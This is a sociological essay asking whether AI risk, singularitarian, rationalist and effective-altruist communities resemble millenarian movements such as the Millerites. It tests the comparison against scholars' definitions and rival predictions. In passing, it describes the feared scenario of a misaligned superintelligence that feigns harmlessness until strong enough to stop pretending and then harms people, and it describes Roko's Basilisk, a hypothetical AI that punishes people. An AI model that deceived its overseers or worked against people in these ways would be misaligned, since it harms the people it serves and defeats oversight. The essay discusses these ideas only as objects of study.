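# AI risk and singularity communities compared with millenarian movements: the sociological evidence

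## Millenarian movements and the AI communities compared with them

A millenarian movement is a group that expects an imminent, total and collective transformation of life on earth, often after a catastrophe. The name comes from the thousand-year reign of Christ in the Book of Revelation, but scholars apply it well beyond Christianity. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism* (2021), an entry in an academic dictionary of such movements, covers the Taiping rebels who nearly brought down China's Qing dynasty, strands of Marxism, and UFO groups that expected visitors from space to change the world. Sociologists have studied for decades how these groups recruit, who leads them, and what members do when the promised date passes without the transformation.

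For at least thirty years, critics have classed some of the people who hope for or fear advanced artificial intelligence as millenarian. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a British newspaper feature on a club of techno-optimists called the Extropians, appeared under a line calling them a cult. A few years later the sociologist James Hughes wrote that most Extropians had adopted "a form of millennial apocalyptic". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who appears at nearly every stage of this history, objected in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* (2002) that the term was prejudicial. Many members of these communities say they are simply responding to evidence about a technology. Whether they are right about the technology is a separate question from whether they behave like a millenarian movement.

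### Two millenarian movements

William Miller, an American veteran of the War of 1812 with little schooling, set out after the war to settle his doubts about the Bible. A verse in Daniel promises that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller read the days as years and the cleansing as Christ's return, and counted from the order to rebuild Jerusalem in 457 BC to arrive at 1843. In *America's Advents*, the historian Alec Ryrie (2017) stresses that Miller reached the same year by several separate calculations and took a long time to convince himself.

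Miller began preaching in 1831 and met a good deal of mockery. In 1839 he converted Joshua Himes, a preacher with a knack for publicity, and over the next four years about four million copies of Millerite publications appeared. Ryrie puts Miller's following in the tens of thousands, and EBSCO's *Millerism* puts it above fifty thousand by 1843. Pressed for a more exact date, Miller said the end would probably come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. It had not come by that summer, when another preacher, Samuel Snow, announced a corrected date of 22 October 1844. Believers gave away money, and some left crops in the field. Himes's weekly paper told its readers that it was making no arrangements for the next issue.

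After the "Great Disappointment", some followers abandoned the movement. Miller and Himes admitted the error, and Miller warned against setting any more dates. Others decided that the date was right but that they had expected the wrong event. Hiram Edson concluded that Christ had entered a sanctuary in heaven that day, and the Seventh-day Adventist church grew out of that reading. Ryrie considers the popular stories of Millerites wearing white robes and crowding onto hilltops mostly malicious invention. One believer who was rumored to have died leaping from a treetop wrote to the local paper to deny it. The most famous study of a failed prophecy concerns a far smaller group, Dorothy Martin's flying-saucer circle of 1954.

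The Branch Davidians came from a group that broke away from the Seventh-day Adventists, who descend from the Millerites. In 1993 they were living in a compound at Waco, Texas, under David Koresh, who taught that the end foretold in Revelation was close. Four federal agents died in an attempt to arrest him. After a 51-day siege, the FBI pumped in tear gas, the compound burned down, and about 75 people died. *The Not-So-New Religious Movements* (Barker, 2014) counts 23 children among the dead.

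### Why sociologists avoid "cult"

Critics of the word "cult" often cite Waco. The Conversation's *Why the label cult gets in the way of understanding new religions* suggests that the FBI might have avoided deaths if it had taken the Davidians' beliefs seriously instead of seeing only a mad leader with brainwashed followers. That may be true, but it can't be tested.

Barker, a sociologist of religion, has a better argument against the word "cult". In ordinary speech it already implies brainwashing, money rackets, sexual abuse and possible violence, so a researcher who wants to find out whether a group does these things can't start by calling it a cult. Scholars have therefore tended since the 1970s to write "new religious movement". The public has not adopted the term, as Thomas and Graham-Hyde (2024) observe in *The C Word*.

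People still use the word "cult" in arguments about AI. In 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, the investor Marc Andreessen responded by blaming "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" and attached a photograph of Charles Manson. Even if the accusation has merit, it is not evidence of how the people accused live.

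The term "new religious movement" also has a problem because, as Barker concedes, scholars have no agreed definition of religion. Barker settles for a broad one, which counts anything that offers answers to questions of ultimate concern. A movement with no god can meet that definition (the Raelians, a UFO group, describe theirs as an atheistic religion), and so could several AI communities. But they would meet it because the definition is broad, and that wouldn't show whether anyone in them behaves like a Millerite.

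### AGI, superintelligence, timelines and p(doom)

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Definitions vary, so two people can agree about everything the machines can do and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived. *Superintelligence* means AI far more capable than the best human minds.

*Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) describes a conversation, recalled by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1958, in which John von Neumann spoke of technology accelerating toward a "singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In the 1960s, I. J. Good proposed a mechanism that he called an intelligence explosion. If people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it can design a better one, which can design a better one still.

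Hopeful people expect the intelligence explosion to end disease and scarcity, and perhaps death. In the fearful version, which Thelot (2026) describes as a critic in *The AI Apocalypse*, the builders give a superintelligence a goal that does not quite match human values. Its pursuit of that goal harms people, because they are in the way or are made of useful material. It may act harmless until it is strong enough to stop pretending. People in the field call the problem of avoiding this outcome the *alignment* problem.

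A *timeline* is a forecast of when AGI or some similar milestone will arrive. Careful timelines give a probability for each year, such as 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2040, to use invented figures. The futurist Ray Kurzweil prefers to give dates without probabilities. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that he expects AI to be able to do everything a human can by 2029, and humans to merge with it by 2045, multiplying their intelligence a billionfold.

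*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Suppose someone gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, and gives catastrophe a 10% chance if it does. That person could honestly report a p(doom) of 10% or 8% (0.8 × 0.1), depending on whether they took the question to assume that AGI arrives. Expecting AGI soon also does not imply a high p(doom); Kurzweil, for example, predicts early dates but is optimistic about the outcome.

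### Who the AI communities are

The Extropians came first, with a magazine, *Extropy*, in 1988 and an e-mail list in 1991. In *Extropy Institute information* (1997), More, the group's president, gives its aim as overcoming the biological, psychological and cultural limits on human life. Members looked forward to living indefinitely, copying their minds into computers, leaving the planet, and having very little government. Catastrophe had little place in these expectations. McClellan reported about 360 paying members and another 500 people following the list. *The Extropian Creed* reports that the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Hughes's essay *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, published by IEET, reports that the e-mail lists had thousands of subscribers over a decade, and that most people who considered themselves extropians had never met another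 one.

The singularitarians were an offshoot of the Extropians. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a restricted mailing list for people who wanted to bring the singularity about as fast as possible. Applicants needed his approval, though he expected to relax the standards for "any random millionaire". He complained that the Extropians talked too little about what to do now and had no resources to do it with. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and who works toward it. Believing that it would happen was not enough. He insisted that the singularity was natural and technological, and he asked anyone who identified it with Armageddon to keep quiet about that. In the same document, he acknowledged that superintelligences might have no particular reason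 to be fond of us, in which case "we get broken up into spare atoms".

That possibility later became the main concern. Yudkowsky now argues that if anyone builds superintelligent AI, everyone will die. A founder of the hopeful singularitarian movement thus became the best-known figure in the movement that fears AI, so quotations from "the singularitarians" need a date. The label's meaning has changed too. LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* records that it once referred in particular to the circle around what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, and that Kurzweil and others have since used it more loosely.

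The rationalists are the readers and writers who gathered around LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and around related blogs. *Rational Magic*, a New Atlantis essay about the scene and some people who drifted away from it, describes a culture devoted to spotting one's own biases and following an argument wherever it leads. Rationalists also hold training workshops, and a minority live in shared houses. They share a method, which doesn't commit them to any view about AI. But AI risk was Yudkowsky's chief concern from the start, and a lot of people who were first drawn by the essays on bias stayed because of the argument about extinction.

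Effective altruism (EA) developed alongside these communities. Its adherents try to use evidence and arithmetic to work out how to do the most good with their money or careers. For many, that means funding malaria nets. Others are *longtermists*, who hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority, and for them preventing an AI catastrophe can outrank nearly everything else. A committed effective altruist may therefore have no opinion on AGI.

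The professional AI safety field consists of people paid to make advanced AI controllable or to measure its dangers, in companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. Many came to the field through LessWrong or EA, though many others did not. Some expect disaster by default, while others see the job as ordinary engineering for an unusually powerful product. They disagree most deeply about whether to work at the companies that build the systems. Former OpenAI staff who thought that company was not careful enough founded Anthropic with money from EA-linked backers, and Anthropic now competes to build the most advanced systems. Some people in the field consider this the responsible course, while others think it adds to the danger.

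Protest groups want to stop the development of advanced AI. PauseAI campaigns for an international halt to training the most powerful systems until someone can show how to make them safe. Stop AI wants a permanent ban, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices. People can join these groups without being familiar with LessWrong, and their main worry may be losing a job, the concentration of power, or a child's future.

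The opposing camp, the *effective accelerationists* or e/acc, wants fast, unregulated AI development and took its name partly to mock EA. Writers disagree about whether e/acc belongs in the same group as the other communities. The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru group transhumanism, the Extropians, the singularitarians, the rationalists, EA and other movements under the label TESCREAL. Torres also includes e/acc and describes the fights between the camps as family disputes. Seth Lazar, another philosopher, told Religion News Service that the scheme is highly polemical and leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, objects to being grouped with Andreessen, who Brennan says expects AI to matter about as much as the internet did.

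The bundle has some merit as a family tree, since the singularitarian mailing list came out of the Extropian one and Yudkowsky went on to found LessWrong. It is close to useless as a unit for studying behaviour, because it groups people who predict extinction with people who laugh at them. Brennan, who lives in the middle of the Bay Area scene, describes parties where about half the guests think the other half is "driving humanity extinct". The two halves share friends and a vocabulary but disagree about what will happen and what to do about it.

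Barker warns students of new religions not to confuse a movement, its leader and its rank and file. The same caution applies to claims about "AI people", a label that covers at least half a dozen movements, which can also be confused with one another. Shared houses among rationalists in Berkeley are no evidence about a civil servant who tests models for dangerous capabilities. Even if Yudkowsky is certain of doom, a PauseAI volunteer may not be. The man charged with the attack on Altman's home had described himself as an "AI safetyist". AI safety advocates overwhelmingly denounced the attack, and whether he was ever one of them depends on whether describing oneself as a member is enough to be one.

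Nobody can give one reliable figure for the size of the present-day communities. The Extropians collected dues, which gives some measure of their membership. LessWrong has accounts, many of them idle. EA has donors and conference attendees, the safety field has salaried posts, and the protest groups have sign-ups and much smaller turnouts at protests. The same person can appear in every one of these counts, so adding them together would not give a meaningful total.

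### What evidence there is

There is little direct evidence about how people in these communities live and think. Researchers have done only a little fieldwork, and some of it consisted of a weekend at a conference or a period of reading a forum without posting. Fieldwork at events also misses people who don't attend, and according to Hughes, most extropians never did.

The rationalist and EA communities survey themselves, unlike most religious movements. Because respondents volunteer, the results lean toward people keen enough to fill in a long questionnaire and miss those who have lost interest.

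Memoirs and interviews are the most vivid sources and need the most care. Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told The New Atlantis that his experience there was like a vitamin deficiency. Torres, a former transhumanist, now goes by "ardent apostate". Both accounts have value even though they come from people who left. But Barker observed that members of new religions keep quiet about embarrassing facts, opponents collect them, and the press wants whatever is most shocking. The same applies to the AI communities, and it can lead to stories like the one about the Millerite in the treetop.

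The AI communities are better documented than one might expect because they held much of their discussion in writing, on public lists and forums. For example, anyone can still read what Yudkowsky wanted from a mailing list in April 1999. The archives over-represent people who posted often, though.

Public forecasts are the firmest evidence because they carry dates and outsiders can check them. They show what prominent people predicted, but much less about what ordinary readers believed or risked on it. Checkers can also disagree about how accurate the forecasts were. In 2010 Kurzweil scored his own past predictions at 86 percent. *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates have been much lower.

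## Three views of what kind of group this is

Scholars, critics and members disagree about what kind of group the AI risk and singularity communities are, though they have looked at much the same books, forums and conferences. Some critics see them as millenarian movements without a god. Most members see themselves as people who studied a technology and became alarmed or hopeful for reasons an outsider could check. A few researchers think the communities do resemble millenarian movements, but only in part of what they do.

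### Millenarian movements in secular dress

The scholar of religion Robert Geraci gave this view its best-known academic form. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), Geraci found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief in popular science books about robots and AI: alienation from the present world, a desire for a heavenly one to replace it, and an expectation of purified bodies in which to live there. Writers such as Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec resent the limits of the body, hope to copy their minds into machines, and look forward to a cosmos full of machine intelligence that never dies. Thelot finds the same complaint about bodies and death in more recent promises about AI.

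But reading Kurzweil doesn't make someone part of a group. For his 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of Second Life, an online virtual world. He has been a visiting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, according to the podcast *Hunger for Wholeness*. Geraci concluded that apocalyptic ideas about AI had helped to shape the priorities of the US National Science Foundation and had caught on among Second Life's users.

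This fieldwork supports the claim that the ideas had spread well beyond a few authors, but it is much weaker evidence about the AI risk community. LessWrong was about a year old when the book came out. Geraci was also mostly interested in futures that people hoped to live in, so how Second Life enthusiasts feel about uploading is little guide to the views of people who expect AI to kill their children.

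Torres and Gebru claim that the seven TESCREAL ideologies share people and institutions. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have grown into one another until nobody can find the boundaries. Their standard example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and helped to found longtermism, and whose Oxford institute shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres and Gebru say they needed the acronym partly because they could hardly mention anyone in the history of AGI without listing several such affiliations.

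On their account, people who fear AGI and people who want it faster expect the same paradise of immortality, abundance and trillions of people among the stars, but disagree about how likely AGI is to kill everyone first. Even Brennan, who objects to the TESCREAL label, conceded to Religion News Service that the two camps have similar views in many ways, and compared them to Lutherans, who hate "a different kind of Lutheran" most.

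Torres calls the movement a secular religion, arguing that atheists who missed the purpose and hope that religion provides set out to build a heaven themselves. After leaving an evangelical upbringing, Torres found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation, Torres also describes a messianic streak, with many members talking literally about saving humanity. Torres left the movement partly because of reading about utopian movements that turned violent. If members believe that reaching paradise justifies the means, it is hard to say what they would refuse to do.

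Gebru focuses more on money. She argues that the belief suits billionaires because it doesn't require them to give up their wealth, and because one accused of mistreating his workers can tell himself that his work protecting everyone who will ever live matters more. In a summary of the pair's academic paper, DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, traces the drive for AGI to twentieth-century eugenics and accuses the movement of using the language of safety to escape accountability. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) extends the criticism to the academic study of existential risk, though he allows that scholars in that field disagree with one another.

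Torres's definition of a "TESCREAList" is too broad to show that people in overlapping networks share a faith. It covers anyone with links to more than one of the seven ideologies, a test that is very easy to pass because the ideologies overlap. A nurse who gives a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and likes a rationalist blog would pass it, but that would reveal little about whether she hopes for eternal life.

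Will Douglas Heaven, a journalist at *MIT Technology Review*, prefers a different comparison. His 2025 essay, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, argues that belief in AGI works like a conspiracy theory. He says believers think they have seen a truth that others miss, hope it will rescue them from the world's troubles, and have a scheme flexible enough to survive when events don't go to plan. A conspiracy theory needs no congregation, so the comparison could explain how the belief spread among investors and executives who have never been to a rationalist meetup. It fits less well in that conspiracy theorists usually think somebody powerful is hiding the truth, while the most powerful AI companies talk about AGI constantly. The charge that the belief is unfalsifiable can still be checked against what believers do when a forecast goes wrong.

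### People responding to evidence

Members of the AI risk community say they are in the position of a volcanologist who tells a town to evacuate. Like a millenarian, she expects an imminent disaster, and she may be intense about it and spend most of her time with other volcanologists, but nobody would call her one, because she has seismograph readings. Members point out that companies are openly trying to build machines more capable than people, and that nobody has a reliable method for controlling such a machine. They say they would worry less if either turned out to be false.

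They also complain that critics use the word "religion" too freely. The rationalist blogger Scott Alexander collected examples of people applying it to environmentalism, liberalism, capitalism and Apple. Any movement that gets people to act together, including a vegan society, will have meetings, jargon and admired authors. Some members ask what anybody would do differently after learning whether rationalism is a religion. That is a fair challenge to an argument over definitions, but it has less force against sociologists, who want to know such things as whether members will stay after a failed prediction.

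In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative. Brennan argues that Torres confuses the premises of a conversation with the beliefs of everybody in it, and that many effective altruists came to worry about AI without wanting to upload their minds or live forever. If so, they accepted the prospect of catastrophe without the hope of paradise, which would be odd for followers of a salvation religion.

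The members' best evidence comes from outside the community. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Neither had started out on LessWrong or the Extropian list. Gebru, a critic of the AI risk community, told the Truthdig audience that neither man had been part of the TESCREAL bundle, and Torres recalled years of trying to work out how to persuade people like them.

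It is unclear how independent Hinton and Bengio were of the AI risk community. The statement came from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit with effective altruist funding. Gebru says that Bengio talked to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, and was suddenly "in full-blown Doomer mode". She also notes that a former student of Hinton's co-founded OpenAI. Bengio himself says that ChatGPT made him think machines might match people much sooner than he had expected. Both accounts could be true, since Bengio could have heard the argument from Tegmark and accepted it because of what he had seen ChatGPT do.

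Gebru takes Bengio's change of mind as a reason to call the movement a secular religion, and wonders whether scientists want to feel important. Her position is hard to refute because it treats a prominent scientist's dismissal of the danger as evidence against the believers and his agreement with them as a conversion. Scientists' views don't settle the matter for the other side either. Gebru reports that Kyunghyun Cho, an influential AI researcher who once worked under Bengio, blames ideologies such as effective altruism for the talk of doom. The cases of the two prizewinners show that a person can reach the community's central belief without having lived in it, but not how the people who do live in it came to believe or what keeps them there.

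Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, acknowledge that some of the field's most revered researchers have issued these warnings, but they see a moral panic, the sociologists' term for public alarm that far exceeds the harm behind it. Officials and newspapers usually stir up such panics about a marginal group. Here, they argue, much of the alarm comes from the companies selling AI, because a product seems more worth buying if it is powerful enough to end civilization. Gebru makes a similar point about Elon Musk, who signed a letter in 2023 asking for a pause in AI development and announced his own AI company within months. This is a plausible account of some executives. It fits Hinton poorly, since he left Google so that he could speak freely, and it fits protesters who want to shut the companies down even less.

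Members worry about their own groups too. Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that every group with an unusual goal, however good, drifts toward cultishness unless its members keep resisting. Brennan, who defends the scene against Torres, has also investigated small rationalist groups that went badly wrong. Members sometimes cite the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs training workshops, as evidence that they can change course. Its staff first thought it important to teach Bayes' theorem, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, but found that teaching it wasn't very useful. The change is to their credit, but giving up a lesson plan is much easier than giving up the belief that the world may end soon.

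Some people close to the scene concede that it hardly matters whether the belief is supernatural. They argue that anyone who really expects to live forever, or to die with everybody else within ten years, will feel and behave much like someone who expects heaven or Judgment Day. This seems right, and it means a group can have evidence for its belief and still be something like a millenarian movement. The volcanologist believes in the eruption because of her readings, but we can't tell from them what she will do if the mountain stays quiet for twenty years, after she has sold her house and all her friends are volcanologists.

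### A partial likeness

The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied a hopeful group and a fearful one. In 2016 she spent two days at a transhumanist conference in Britain, run by a student-founded philosophical society. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but only fifty or sixty people came, with about four men for every woman. One speaker called for an end to all suffering through technology and told an audience of young academics that writing journal articles wasn't enough. Singler suggested to the organizers that their search for a single ultimate rule of ethics sounded rather like talk about God, which they strongly denied.

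For the fearful group she read LessWrong without posting. Her main case is Roko's Basilisk, an argument that a user called Roko put on the forum in 2010. Suppose a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible. The sooner people build it, the more good it can do, so it might have a reason to punish anyone who knew that it could exist and did nothing to help. Death would be no escape, because the machine could create a simulated copy of the person and torment that. The argument threatens only people who have heard it, so anyone who passes it on puts the listener in danger. (A basilisk is a mythical creature that kills people who look at it.)

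Yudkowsky banned all discussion of the topic and said the post had psychologically damaged at least some readers. The ban made the argument famous. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, Singler interprets the episode as *implicit religion*, meaning religious patterns in the lives of people who consider themselves secular. Her title refers to Blaise Pascal, who argued that it is prudent to live as if God exists because the stakes are eternal. She finds it telling that this happened on a forum whose users treat religion with contempt and set rationality against it.

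Some of those users noticed the likeness themselves. They brought up Pascal, and a few said they had heard the same thing in Sunday school. An old religious argument in a new form apparently terrified a few readers, while others recognized it and made jokes. Nobody knows how many people reacted each way, so it is hard to use the episode as evidence for any general claim about the forum. Singler's more useful observation may be that hope and fear were both tied to action. People at the conference were told that they must act to end suffering, and people on the forum could give money or work on making AI safe. Scholars call belief in a catastrophe that human action can still prevent *avertive apocalypticism*.

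James Hughes, the sociologist who saw millennial thinking in the Extropians, takes the argument furthest. He had helped run the World Transhumanist Association, so he knew the people he was writing about. In a chapter of the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he treats millennial thinking as a common human reaction to large threats and hopes, including real ones. It can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, passive because they think the outcome is fixed, or prone to magical thinking and sectarian quarrels. Hughes wants to guard against these errors while keeping the energy, which can push slow institutions to deal with a danger they would rather ignore.

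Hughes's position is attractive because it lets researchers study people who believe in the threat without first deciding whether it is real. It also risks explaining any behavior, since members who act like Millerites can be said to show the millennial tendency, and those who act like engineers can be said to have guarded against it. The claim of a partial likeness is useful only if it specifies which members will behave in which way.

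### Rival predictions

The three views imply different predictions about four kinds of behaviour. These predictions follow fairly directly from what proponents of each view say, although the proponents did not make them.

| Behaviour | If these are millenarian movements | If members are responding to evidence | If the likeness is partial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which way forecasts move | The end stays near, and disappointing news rarely pushes it back | Forecasts move later as well as earlier, and informed outsiders' forecasts move with them | Published forecasts follow the news, while the sense of urgency hardly changes |
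| What follows a missed date | Members reinterpret the prediction or set a new date, and the most committed stay | The forecaster admits the miss, loses some credit and changes the method | Members correct the forecast and carry on with the same work and friends |
| Deference to a leader | Members follow the leader, even through a reversal | Members reject a leader's conclusions openly and keep their standing | Deference is strong in small, close groups and weak elsewhere |
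| Cost of leaving | High for anyone who stops believing | About the cost of changing careers | High only for people whose home, job and friends are all in the group |

To illustrate the first row, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by a certain year, and a new system is about to take a test. She thinks the system has a 50% chance of passing, and a pass would raise her forecast to 60%. A failure must then lower it to 20%, because the two possible forecasts must average to her current 40% (0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%). If her forecast would stay at 40% after a failure, she already expects it to rise, so she should have started higher.

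An honest forecaster can revise a date in the same direction for years if all the surprises point that way. So timelines that keep getting shorter during a period of fast progress are weak evidence of millenarianism. It would be stronger evidence if members could not name any result that had made them push a date back. Dates that slip later are also ambiguous, since a reasonable person who expected something by now and hasn't seen it will often move the date.

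A missed date is informative only if people had committed themselves to it. Millerites who left their crops in the field had a great deal to explain on 23 October 1844, the day after Christ was supposed to return. A blogger who gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by last year has nothing to explain, because that forecast already treated a miss as the likely outcome.

Agreement with a leader does not by itself show deference, since two people may simply find the same argument convincing. Better evidence comes from cases in which a prominent figure such as Yudkowsky changes position and his readers either follow without new reasons or keep their earlier view. What happens to readers who argue back also matters.

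The clearest way to tell a partial likeness from a full one is to look at how hard it is to leave. Suppose two people both put p(doom) at 50%. One is an engineer in Leeds who reads about AI at weekends. The other works for an AI safety nonprofit in Berkeley, rents a room from a colleague and met her partner at a rationalist party. If the belief itself produces millenarian behaviour, both should find it painful to give up. If the likeness is partial, the engineer can change his mind easily, while the woman in Berkeley may need a new job and somewhere else to live.

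## Do AI communities meet scholars' definitions of a millenarian movement?

No AI community meets the strictest scholarly definition of a millenarian movement. Hopeful singularitarians meet some of the looser ones. People who work to prevent an AI catastrophe are harder to classify, because scholars wrote most of the definitions for groups that look forward to the end.

### Four scholars' definitions

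The classic definition comes from Norman Cohn, a historian of revolutionary religious movements in medieval Europe. Wessinger (2024), in *Why Study Millennialism Today?*, quotes his five criteria. The movement must expect a salvation that is collective (enjoyed by the faithful as a group), terrestrial (on earth, not in heaven), imminent (coming soon and suddenly) and total (making life perfect, not just better). Believers must also expect it to come from agencies "consciously regarded as supernatural". Wessinger (2005), in *New Religious Movements*, quotes another version, in which Cohn calls this last criterion "miraculous" and allows people to do some of the work with supernatural help.

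The sociologist Yonina Talmon kept four of the five criteria. *Millenarism* (Talmon, 1968) defines these movements as quests for salvation that are total, imminent, this-worldly, collective and "ultimate", meaning final and irreversible. Her list omits the supernatural, but she still includes it in her account of how these movements think. She writes that they believe history follows a predetermined plan and stay vague about how the new order will arrive, trusting God to bring it about. Secular revolutionaries seem to her only "semireligious". Most of the movements she surveyed expect a catastrophe followed by redemption, though some expect only one of the two.

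Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of new religions, loosened Cohn's definition because too many groups did not fit it. Members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves together in California in 1997, had given up on the earth and expected new bodies aboard a spacecraft. Other UFO groups await visitors who obey the laws of nature. Wessinger defines millennialism as belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation, on earth or in heaven, that removes "the unpleasant limitations of the human condition". In her definition, a divine or superhuman agent brings about this transition, alone or with the help of people who follow its plan.

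Wessinger also distinguishes two types of millennialism. *Catastrophic* millennialists think people are so corrupt that a higher power must destroy the old order first. *Progressive* millennialists think the world is improving and that people can build the collective salvation themselves by following the plan. Progressive movements can still be deadly, and her examples include Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved. She has also classed a Korean Confucian movement as millennialist, although its members expect a perfect society to develop gradually. She has now relaxed all of Cohn's criteria except "collective".

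*Avertive Apocalypticism* (Wojcik, 2011) sets out a separate category for people who predict imminent destruction but believe they can prevent it through "specific spiritual or ritual actions". The Aetherius Society, a UFO religion founded in the 1950s, stores its members' prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and discharges them when disaster threatens. Members credit this with ending the Cold War. When a group also expects a paradise after the rescue, Wojcik calls the belief *avertive millennialism*.

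Scholars choose among these definitions partly for convenience. The theologian Jayne Svenungsson concedes in *Millenarianism* that any exact definition must be to some extent stipulative. So a critic who calls an AI community millenarian should say whose definition they are using.

### The criteria applied to three groups

The best evidence about the singularitarians is what Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky published, while the best evidence about the AI risk workers is their warnings and stated probabilities.

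In a 2024 essay, Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence might be a few thousand days away. In another essay that year, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI might compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten, and might double the human lifespan. He also warned against describing technological goals in religious terms.

| Criterion | Singularitarians who expect a good outcome | AI risk workers who expect a probable catastrophe | Company leaders who promise abundance |
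|---|---|---|---|
| Collective | Probably. Kurzweil expects humans in general to merge with AI. A judge could object that believers get no special place. | Everyone would die together, but that isn't salvation. The answer changes for workers who also expect a paradise if AI goes well. | Probably. OpenAI's stated mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity. A judge could doubt that its owners will share. |
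| Earthly | Mostly. Minds in computers and colonies in space are physical, but much of that future is somewhere other than the earth. | Yes, for the catastrophe. There may be no salvation to locate. | Yes. Amodei writes mainly about health, wealth and peace in this world. |
| Imminent | Yes for human-level AI by 2029. Kurzweil chose 2045 for the singularity back in 2005, and a judge could say that forty years isn't "soon". | Many think it could happen within years or decades. The dispute is over whether "could" is enough. | Yes by Altman's estimate, though he allowed that it might take longer. Amodei's changes would take years, which may not count as sudden. |
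| Total | Yes. Kurzweil expects intelligence to grow a billionfold, and many singularitarians hope to abolish death. | Extinction would change everything, but Cohn meant perfection. | Disputed. Doubling the lifespan would transform society, but people would still die. |
| Ultimate | Disputed. Kurzweil treats technological acceleration as a regular law, but he expects growth to continue, with no final state. | Extinction is final. But these workers think that people can still change the outcome, so they see no fixed plan. | Mostly no. The leaders expect more progress after the abundance arrives. |
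| Miraculous | No if the agent must be supernatural. Probably yes if "superhuman" is enough. | No if the agent must be supernatural. A superintelligence would be superhuman, but in the forecast it kills people. | No if the agent must be supernatural. A judge could call AI a tool that the companies run. |
| Preventable catastrophe | Rarely central. Yudkowsky admitted the danger in 2000 and still wanted the singularity soon. | Yes if research and laws count as prevention. No if it has to be spiritual. | Partly. Altman and Amodei signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and both still build the systems. |

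AI communities don't clearly meet the "collective" criterion, though it looks like the easiest. Cohn meant salvation for the faithful, and Talmon thinks millenarian movements always separate God's people inside the movement from the ungodly outside it. Even when the message is for all mankind, people have to repent to be saved. But nobody has to believe in superintelligence to benefit from a cure it discovers, and believing in it won't save anyone from extinction.

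Thelot argues that this salvation is selective because only rich people will be able to afford to upload their minds or leave the planet. That may be right, but it would select people by wealth rather than faith. A billionaire who thought the singularity was nonsense could still buy a place, whereas Millerite preachers would not have offered salvation to unbelievers. The closest thing to a division by faith is Roko's Basilisk, an imagined machine that punishes people who knew about it and didn't help, but most AI risk workers don't organize their lives around it.

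### Superintelligence as a superhuman agent

Cohn's phrase "consciously regarded" makes the believers' own view decisive. Yudkowsky insisted in 2000 that the singularity would be natural and technological. An observer such as Geraci may find that Yudkowsky's hopes resemble Christian ones, but the resemblance doesn't show that Yudkowsky consciously believes in the supernatural. The singularitarians therefore don't meet Cohn's definition as worded, and neither do the other two groups.

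At first sight, AI communities qualify after all under Wessinger's word "superhuman". If visitors from space who obey physics can count as superhuman, it's hard to see why a machine far more capable than any human couldn't, since both would be natural beings with powers that people lack.

But the UFO groups think that the visitors already exist and have told someone what to do. Wessinger requires any human helpers to work according to the superhuman agent's will and plan. A superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it can't have given AI researchers instructions, and they don't report any. They are trying to build or control one using plans that people made.

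Wessinger doesn't hold every case to that standard, however. She counts the Khmer Rouge as progressive millennialists, even though they took no orders from a god or a space visitor, because they believed in progress so fervently that they killed to speed it up. If belief in a law of history can replace belief in a superhuman plan, Kurzweil's belief in accelerating technology probably can too. Hopeful singularitarians would then fit her definition rather well, while a company leader who expects better medicine would fit it badly. Crockford similarly separates apocalyptic predictions about AI from more moderate ones in which technology improves the quality of life without leading to eternal life.

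CenSAMM defines *technological millenarianism* as a secular belief that new technology will perfect the world, as the kingdom of Jesus would for Christians. This definition doesn't require a superhuman agent. Singularitarians meet it easily, but it is a weak test because the category exists to describe hopes like theirs.

### Probability and expectation

Talmon describes millenarians as people who feel sure that they are on the winning side of history. Someone who gives AI catastrophe a 20% chance has no such certainty. She thinks catastrophe will probably not happen, so she doesn't expect it in the ordinary sense of the word.

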